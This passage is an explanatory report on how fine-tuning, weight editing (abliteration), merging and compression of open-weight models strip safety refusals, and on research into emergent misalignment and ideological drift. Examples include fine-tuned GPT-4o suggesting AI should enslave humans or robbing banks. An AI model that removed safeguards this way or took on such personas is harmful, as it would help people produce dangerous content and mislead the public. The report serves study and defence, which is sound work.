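# Fine-Tuning and Secondary Development of Foundation Models: How They Amplify Risk and Affect Public Information

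## What can be changed in a foundation model after its release?

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a language model that anyone can download, to refuse many harmful requests. Orenguteng, an outside developer, then retrained it and put the new version online as *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored*, describing it as "highly compliant with any requests, even unethical ones".

Llama 3 8B is a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A fairly small number of companies make such models, and many more people build on them. These downstream developers retrain the models on their own data, edit them, blend them, shrink them and package them into products, all of which counts as secondary development. Fine-tuning, the best-known kind, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much secondary development is useful, but some of it removes the original developer's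 safeguards against harmful output, and some of it changes what a model writes about politics or the news. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, showed 212,958 downloads of Orenguteng's version of Llama 3 8B for a single month in early 2025, a count that may include repeat downloads by the same person.

### Training, weights and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The American public radio network NPR (2026), in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights, which an algorithm sets during training. The model produces an output, and the algorithm measures how far that output is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

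Developers train a foundation model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns language and acquires most of its knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. In post-training, which takes much less computing power, developers teach the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Because the model learns to refuse after it has acquired most of its knowledge, removing the refusals need not remove the knowledge.

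Trained-in refusals are part of a model's weights and are copied with them. Filters are separate programs that read the request or the answer and block what looks harmful. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with filters, web access and a chat window. When a company runs the whole system on its own servers, users cannot change or remove the filters. Users who have the weights also run the software around them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters trivial to disable in that situation. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, therefore depends mainly on its trained-in refusals after release. Orenguteng's retraining removed those refusals, and the model's page advises anyone who offers it as a service to first add an external safeguard, which it calls an "alignment layer".

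### The kinds of modification

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and example answers, which makes similar answers more likely. A hospital might use radiology reports. Someone who wants an uncensored model (one whose maker has deliberately removed its refusals) can use conversations with every refusal deleted. The answers can also come from a stronger model, a technique called distillation, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

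In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and the training shifts the weights towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement training, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, based on human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Companies use both methods to teach models to refuse certain requests, but downstream developers can also use them to reduce refusals, for example by marking every refusal as the worse answer.

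Weight editing skips most of this. In the most common form, abliteration, a developer looks for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, and alters the weights to suppress it. A free tool called Heretic automates the process, and NPR reports that it needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. The edit seems less precise than its users often claim when they call it surgical. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and edited versions of two models across 10,800 decisions, using a task that never provoked a refusal in the originals, so any difference after the edit was a side effect. The edited Gemma model expressed less confidence than its original, while the edited Qwen model expressed more.

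Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. It needs no training data. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models, and the one that complied most often with unsafe requests was a merge. One of the models used to make it was also tested and refused more often than the merge did.

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller copy can run on an ordinary laptop instead of needing a good graphics card. Compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but some of it can be lost. The maker of *Llama 3.1 8B Lexi Uncensored V2*, a later version of Orenguteng's model, warns on its page that the 4-bit copy sometimes refuses requests again, apparently because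 compression removed part of the fine-tuning. This is one developer's observation rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a compressed copy needs its own test.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Anyone with the weights can do all of the above, in any order and as often as they like. Some companies keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service; Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version on its own machines and gives the customer access to it without handing over the weights. Such a service can cover supervised fine-tuning and, if the company offers them, preference and reinforcement training. Customers cannot edit, merge or compress the weights directly, because they don't have them.

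The company can also screen the training data and keep its filters running. These measures don't prevent all misuse, and Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning services. The bigger difference from an open-weight model is that the company can withdraw a version that goes wrong. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month, because existing copies keep working whatever OpenAI does.

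### Why modification is cheap

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 of them, and full fine-tuning adjusts every one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the matrix and learns a correction to add to it. The correction has the same shape as the matrix, but it is the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The number 16 is the rank, which the developer picks. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the count of trained numbers is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

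16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

That is 0.8% of the original matrix. At rank 1 it would be 8,192 numbers, or 0.05%.

The product of the two thin matrices can still change all 16.8 million entries. The low rank limits how varied those changes can be, because each row of the correction must be a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that the change a developer wants is simple, even when the model is complex.

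Small adapters are enough for many narrow tasks. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 adapters matched the accuracy of fully reinforcement-trained models on two mathematics tests while changing 0.27–0.49% of the parameters, although they were trained to imitate models that had already gone through that training. A rank-1 adapter in *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) had 676,416 numbers, 0.09% of its model, and got all 128 items right on one test of spatial reasoning and at least 196 of 200 on another. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses updates of under 10,000 numbers. But these are small, well-defined skills. In *ThinkyMachines* (2025), Kellogg summarises research from the company Thinking Machines as showing that adapters equal full fine-tuning as long as the data set is small and the job is not pre-training.

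Training 0.8% of a model's numbers takes far more than 0.8% of the memory and computing used in full fine-tuning, because the frozen weights still have to sit in memory and every training example still has to pass through them. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the trained numbers by a factor of 10,000 but the memory by only a factor of three. Computing falls even less, to about 67% of what full fine-tuning uses, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*. Storing the frozen weights in 4-bit form lets one graphics processor fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters, according to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). Companies also rent out the hardware, and Thinking Machines sells adapter training through a service called Tinker. The most important saving is that someone else has already paid for the pre-training.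 Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA to strip most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

### Ordinary reasons to modify a model

The same low cost makes secondary development worthwhile for people who could never train a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as adapting models to minority languages that large developers serve poorly, and to specialist work like legal drafting and medical notes. A clinic or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep confidential records away from outside servers. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works and to look for its flaws.

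Even removing a model's refusals has defenders besides the people who do it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models altered this way help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

Developers also modify models to remove political censorship. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, responded to questions on topics that China censors with approved Communist Party messaging, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The American search company Perplexity retrained the model to answer them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and that it matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity also calls the new answers unbiased and accurate, though this is its own assessment. The label "uncensored" indicates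 little about risk, because it is applied to both this model and Orenguteng's. Perplexity set out to change the answers on a range of political subjects, while Orenguteng wanted a model that would comply with any request.

### Risk amplification

A modification amplifies risk when it increases the likelihood, severity or reach of a harm compared with the unmodified model. The comparison matters because unmodified models can also cause harm. Sokhansanj tested five unmodified models and 20 modified ones with 50 unsafe prompts, some of which requested election disinformation. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the modified ones with 80.0%, an increase of about 61 percentage points. This estimate is approximate because the test did not pair each modified model with the model it was made from, and one of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the prompts.

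Higher compliance makes a harm more likely, provided that somebody asks for it. Severity rises when the modification adds something the parent lacked, such as skill at a malicious task. Reach grows when more people can run the model or see its output. A compressed copy may write nothing that its parent would not, but still reach further because it runs on a laptop, where no company can monitor it. A modification can also increase one of the three while reducing another. For example, the 4-bit version of Orenguteng's later model runs on more machines but seems to refuse more often.

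Policy debates often use a different baseline, comparing a release with everything already available, including other models and older technologies. Bengio and colleagues call the added risk "marginal risk". An uncensored copy of Llama amplifies risk relative to the original Llama, but it adds very little marginal risk if many such copies already exist. Bengio and colleagues warn, though, that small increments can add up to a large increase in risk.

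### The information ecosystem

The information ecosystem is the set of people, outlets, platforms, search engines and AI systems through which a public gets and checks its information. A modified model can enter it as a writer of articles and posts, or as a chatbot that people consult directly. Researchers can measure at least four properties of the ecosystem:

- Accuracy is the share of checkable claims that are true.
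- Diversity is the range of independent sources and viewpoints. A hundred websites that rewrite one article add volume without adding any.
- Traceability is how easily a reader can find out who or what produced an item. Labels, watermarks and signed records help, where producers use them.
- Trust is how far people believe what they read, which surveys can measure. More of it is only an improvement if the sources deserve it.

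A refusal test records what a model can write, but no test of a model on its own measures whether people use it, how many people read the resulting articles, or whether those readers come to believe something new. Each of these needs its own data, and a change in one does not establish a change in the others. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), for example, offers evidence of use in its judgement that a Russian network of fake news sites likely ran either Orenguteng's model or another uncensored Llama model.

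## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards?

Developers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on ordinary questions and answers may end up with a model that complies with more harmful requests than the original, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The company may not notice the change and may put the model into a product without checking. People can also remove refusals on purpose, which is cheap and works on all the major open-weight families. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that it takes minutes.

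### The first tests

Most later research starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful. The second contained no harmful content but gave the model a new, obedient identity. The third was ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. For Llama, they also used a set of questions about images.

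To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. After one pass of training on Alpaca, this rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively, and training on the image questions raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 18.8%. The two kinds of data designed as attacks raised the rate far more. But Llama-2 also refused fewer harmful requests after training on ordinary data with the officially recommended settings, so careless training can't be the whole explanation.

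### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, training Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In every case, the models fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests after fine-tuning. In the most variable case, that share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

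*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) found much less change in Llama 3.1 8B. Three automated methods of finding prompts that get past refusals succeeded 18.8% of the time on average against the original model, and 20.0–21.7% after it was fine-tuned on general, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. The percentages for each method move in steps of 1.25 points, which implies about 80 test requests. The largest rise for any one method (5 points) would then be four requests, which could easily be noise.

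Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of those versions.

Two other studies differ on how much safety fine-tuning removes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found severe safety losses after training on only 100 ordinary examples. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose training settings by how well the model learned its task, as a practitioner would. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, and both of their 8-billion-parameter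 models ended about as safe as they had started.

Four of these studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so their results for this one model show how much depends on the training and the test:

| Study | Training on harmless data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | LoRA, general or specialist data | 18.8% | 20.0–21.7% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | LoRA, maths, science or reading questions | 5.1% | 3.6–7.8% |
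| Cao and colleagues | LoRA, maths or medical questions | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA, general or coding instructions | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, general or coding instructions | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 100 general instructions | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 5,000 general instructions | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, 100 general instructions | 6.2% | 75.4% |

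The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different requests and different judges. After training on maths, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. Judges also make mistakes. Some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and did the same with harmful requests. The automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

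Fine-tuning still weakens safeguards in open-weight models, and there is no sign that the effect has steadily declined since 2023. It may be smaller in larger models. In Cao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on general and coding instructions raised harmful compliance to 23–34% in Qwen3-8B but only to 13–22% in Qwen3-32B. However, this comparison covers only one model family, and they tested no larger models.

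The clearest improvement is in a company's own service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI in 2025, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after the training. If so, the result reflects an improvement in the service and is little evidence about the underlying model.

### Does the model forget its safety training?

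If none of the fine-tuning examples contains a refusal, training doesn't reward the model for refusing, and the weights behind that behaviour can drift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as one possible cause of weakened safeguards but didn't test it.

Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained the model on its own answers. This weakened its safeguards much less than training on the original answers did, so the harm comes mostly from new material rather than from the training process. The order of training also seems to matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work by Ung and colleagues, who found that models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

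Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests the models have not forgotten what a harmful request is. They measured this with probes, simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity into a score for how harmful a request looks. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the gap in scores between harmful and harmless requests was 97–113% of its original size in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

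The change came slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins. The gap there shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. One request asked Llama 3.1 8B how to rob a bank. Its score at this position is measured on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The score fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model began planning the robbery. After training on maths problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

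A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The near-perfect result also depends partly on the test requests. With requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request. Even so, this is strong evidence against literal forgetting. Guo and colleagues also report that ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that had lost the distinction itself would probably need more examples to relearn it.

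### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each choice depends on the text so far, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly works by teaching the model to open with a refusal, and changes little about what the model would write after any other opening.

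"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answers were started for it with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A token-by-token comparison also found that the safety-trained model differed from the base model much more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

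This would explain why fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safeguards. The answers in a dataset like Alpaca almost always start on the task immediately, so training on them makes the model more likely to do the same. If this carries over to harmful requests, the model starts to answer them and is then unlikely to switch to a refusal.

In the 2024 study, researchers also tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-2 on summaries of conversations while holding the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original model. Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after normal fine-tuning, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports a similar benefit from stabilizing the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens.

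Of the three explanations, this one has the best direct support, and it fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the change appears just before the answer begins. It also shows why one argument against forgetting is weak. Guo and colleagues found that starting answers with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model, and concluded that its safety knowledge was intact. But a similar opening also works on a base model with no safety training, so the result is weak evidence that the damaged model had kept its safety knowledge.

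Shallow refusals seem avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that changing the order of safety examples during training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole answer, with a large gain well past the opening.

### Overlap between tasks and refusals

A model may also use some of the same internal components to perform tasks and to refuse requests, so that training changes both at once. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) finds such an overlap in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads carry signals related to both refusing and making things up. The paper's analysis suggests that when fine-tuning for accuracy weakens the signals for making things up, it also weakens the signals for refusing.

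Other researchers look for the overlap in the training examples. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and some harmless examples push in nearly the same direction as harmful ones. These conflicting examples can make the loss of safeguards worse, but leaving them out does not prevent it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, the model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second way of ranking the examples, the figure was 66.7%, and in one version of the model the examples ranked as safer weakened safeguards more than the random ones did.

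Overlap inside the model is harder to rule out. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a training method that protects the internal structure behind refusals. In two models trained on maths, this method preserved safety much better than standard LoRA. Cao and colleagues also ran a second probe to detect whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm. At the position just before the answer begins, this probe was less accurate in every fine-tuned model, including those that still refused. Ordinary training thus seems to change the model's internal state at this position in general, and refusals happen to depend on that state.

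Overlap and shallow refusals would then be two descriptions of much the same problem, though the causal evidence is incomplete. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal activity from before the damage into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But a model computes its next word directly from that layer, so the result was close to guaranteed. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change they measured causes the lost refusals or only accompanies them.

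### Why the loss varies

In Cao and colleagues' tests, the type of data mattered most. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, training on Dolly did so in 18, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals. A likely reason is that harmful requests usually look like general instructions, so habits learned from general instructions carry over to them more easily than habits learned from maths problems. Maths problems can still weaken safeguards, however. They raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, and *RefusalGuard* reports that they substantially weakened safeguards in Llama 3.1 8B, although the same problems did not do so in Cao and colleagues' tests.

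Training settings determine how far the weights move. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the error changes as a weight changes. The developer picks the learning rate, and a higher rate makes each step longer. Smaller batches average the gradient over fewer examples, which makes the direction of each step more erratic. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers from Llama-2. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, did less damage to safeguards than full fine-tuning in both studies that compared them, but this advantage faded with more data.

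Stopping training early doesn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues trained for only 25 steps, making five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20. In one set of 200-step runs by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 steps. The evidence on longer training conflicts. Fraser and colleagues saw harmful answers stay high or keep rising with further passes, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw them fall again and could not explain why.

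Finally, fine-tuning weakens some models' safeguards more than others. Training on the conversation summaries that raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 23.4% barely changed the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, which went from 1.8% to 2.0%. Differences in the original safety training may well explain this, but companies rarely publish enough about that training for outsiders to check.

### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

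The usual benchmarks test a model's knowledge, which comes mostly from pre-training, and don't test its refusals. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so a model can do well on it without refusing anything. Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains no refusals, so the model only practices answering.

Refusals may also be more fragile than other answers. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For refusals, 49% of that sensitivity lay along the most important direction in each part of the model, compared with 27% for science questions. If refusals depend on fewer directions, a small change along one of them can weaken refusals a lot.

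In their LoRA results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 65.3% after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, while its harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. A developer who checked only the benchmark would see a small and perhaps acceptable drop. Full fine-tuning, a harsher method, cut the score to 28.0% on the same examples, a drop the developer would notice. That score is close to the 25% that guessing would achieve, so part of the damage in that case was to the model's general ability.

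### What refusals never covered

A model's refusals give some protection against misleading text, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken that protection more than most others. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fraud and deception, political campaigning, malware and economic harm were consistently among the categories where safety fell most across all their tests with ordinary data. Fraser and colleagues' test requests included some for fake news and for the promotion of political beliefs. OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning during the tests, so a company can also catch some of these requests without relying on the model to refuse them.

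But the requests in such tests are mostly open about their harmful purpose, which is what refusal training teaches models to recognise. Someone who wants misleading text can instead ask for a news article in a different tone, a summary that leaves out one side, or twenty versions of the same post. These look like ordinary editing jobs, and a model can't tell from the wording whether the source is false or where the result will appear. Training a model to refuse them would also make it useless to many honest writers. Refusal training can go too far even with openly harmful requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions.

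An unmodified model will usually rewrite articles when asked, so losing its refusals adds little for someone who needs only that. Fine-tuning can still change qualities such as the articles' slant, accuracy and persuasiveness, which refusal tests don't measure.

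## Can training on one subject change what a model says about others?

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that never appear in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start recommending crimes, and a model fine-tuned only on economics questions may move to the right or left on criminal justice. It can be hard to guess the direction of the change from a model's label. In one test, a model adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian propaganda less than a model adapted for Russian speakers.

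### Early ideological models

The first people to give language models a political slant did so deliberately, by training them on political text. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist writings. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained an open-weight model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist content. His model, GPT-4chan, reproduced the board's tone and opinions, and his bots posted thousands of its messages there.

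In 2023, data scientist David Rozado spent less than $300 turning a version of GPT-3 into RightWingGPT, a model that gave right-leaning answers on political orientation tests. Projects like this showed that a slant is cheap to add, but they didn't show much about spillover to other subjects, because each model mostly expressed the kind of opinions found in its own training data.

### Emergent misalignment

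In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of their paper, reports that the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave misaligned answers to around 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

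The accidental loss of refusals matters mainly when somebody makes a harmful request, but an emergently misaligned model can give a harmful answer to a harmless question. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

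The effect comes from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data.

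Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require safety training either. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. The misalignment therefore can't just be a side effect of losing refusals.

The apparent purpose of a bad answer also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' models did not become broadly misaligned when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational material. This suggests that the model learns from what the answers imply about whoever is giving them, as well as from the flawed code.

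Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. Paulo and colleagues found it in every model they tested from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. After training on bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on just 5% of the data produced a rate as low as 20% or as high as 60%, depending on which examples were selected. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples only cut the rate from 45% to 40%, so filtering out the worst examples is not enough.

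These percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a harmful answer. Many studies use fewer than 50 test questions, chosen because they might bring out bad behaviour, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The rate also depends on which AI judge is used and what score counts as misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours such as deception, discrimination and flattery, across eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, which supports the basic finding.

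### The persona explanation

To find out why training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. The researchers compared these features before and after fine-tuning. One that became more active afterwards responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

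Artificially raising this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including unpleasant ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

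The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, so other features must contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that raising them again can restore good behaviour. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on the intent implied by the data or on the training process itself. They argue that researchers can't yet choose between these explanations because each is based on a different mix of models and data.

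The amount of bad data also matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the ordinary test still detected no misalignment.

### Ideological generalisation

A developer could avoid emergent misalignment by removing wrong or harmful answers from the training data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether data that passes such a check could still change a model's views on other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and later the open-weight Gemma-3, on small sets of questions and answers, mostly 50 to 200 per set. Claude models wrote most of the answers, the researchers reviewed them, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

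The main datasets pair the same 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. One question is about the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All the answers are in dry academic prose and don't mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. Other datasets cover taste in music, food safety, business finance, workplace advice and supplement marketing.

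To measure the result, an AI judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The ideological shift on a subject is:

shift = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before

Across ten subjects outside economics, the average shift was −0.20 after right-leaning training and +0.20 after left-leaning training. Answers on all ten subjects, including health, education and cultural taste, moved in the expected direction both times. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by 0.05 or less. Graham and colleagues call this spread to other subjects ideological generalisation.

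They also wanted to know whether fine-tuning does more than simply showing a model some examples. For this comparison, they put five training questions and answers into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. This technique is known as few-shot prompting. The second measure, amplification, is then:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

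On criminal justice questions, the original model's answers averaged about 0.65. Training on right-leaning economics data lowered the average by 0.31, to about 0.34, while few-shot prompting with the same kind of data raised it by 0.11, to about 0.76. The amplification is the change from training minus the change from prompting, or −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42.

In this example, prompting moved the model to the left and fine-tuning moved it to the right. This conflicts with Graham and colleagues' suggestion that developers can use few-shot prompting as a cheap preview of the direction of the shift. The preview worked well for left-leaning economics, where both methods moved all ten subjects leftward and fine-tuning added only about 0.04 on average. For right-leaning economics, prompting moved four of the ten subjects in the wrong direction (three of them by 0.02 or less), and the average amplification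 was −0.19. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five examples may not be enough to move it right.

### Extreme answers and dangerous beliefs

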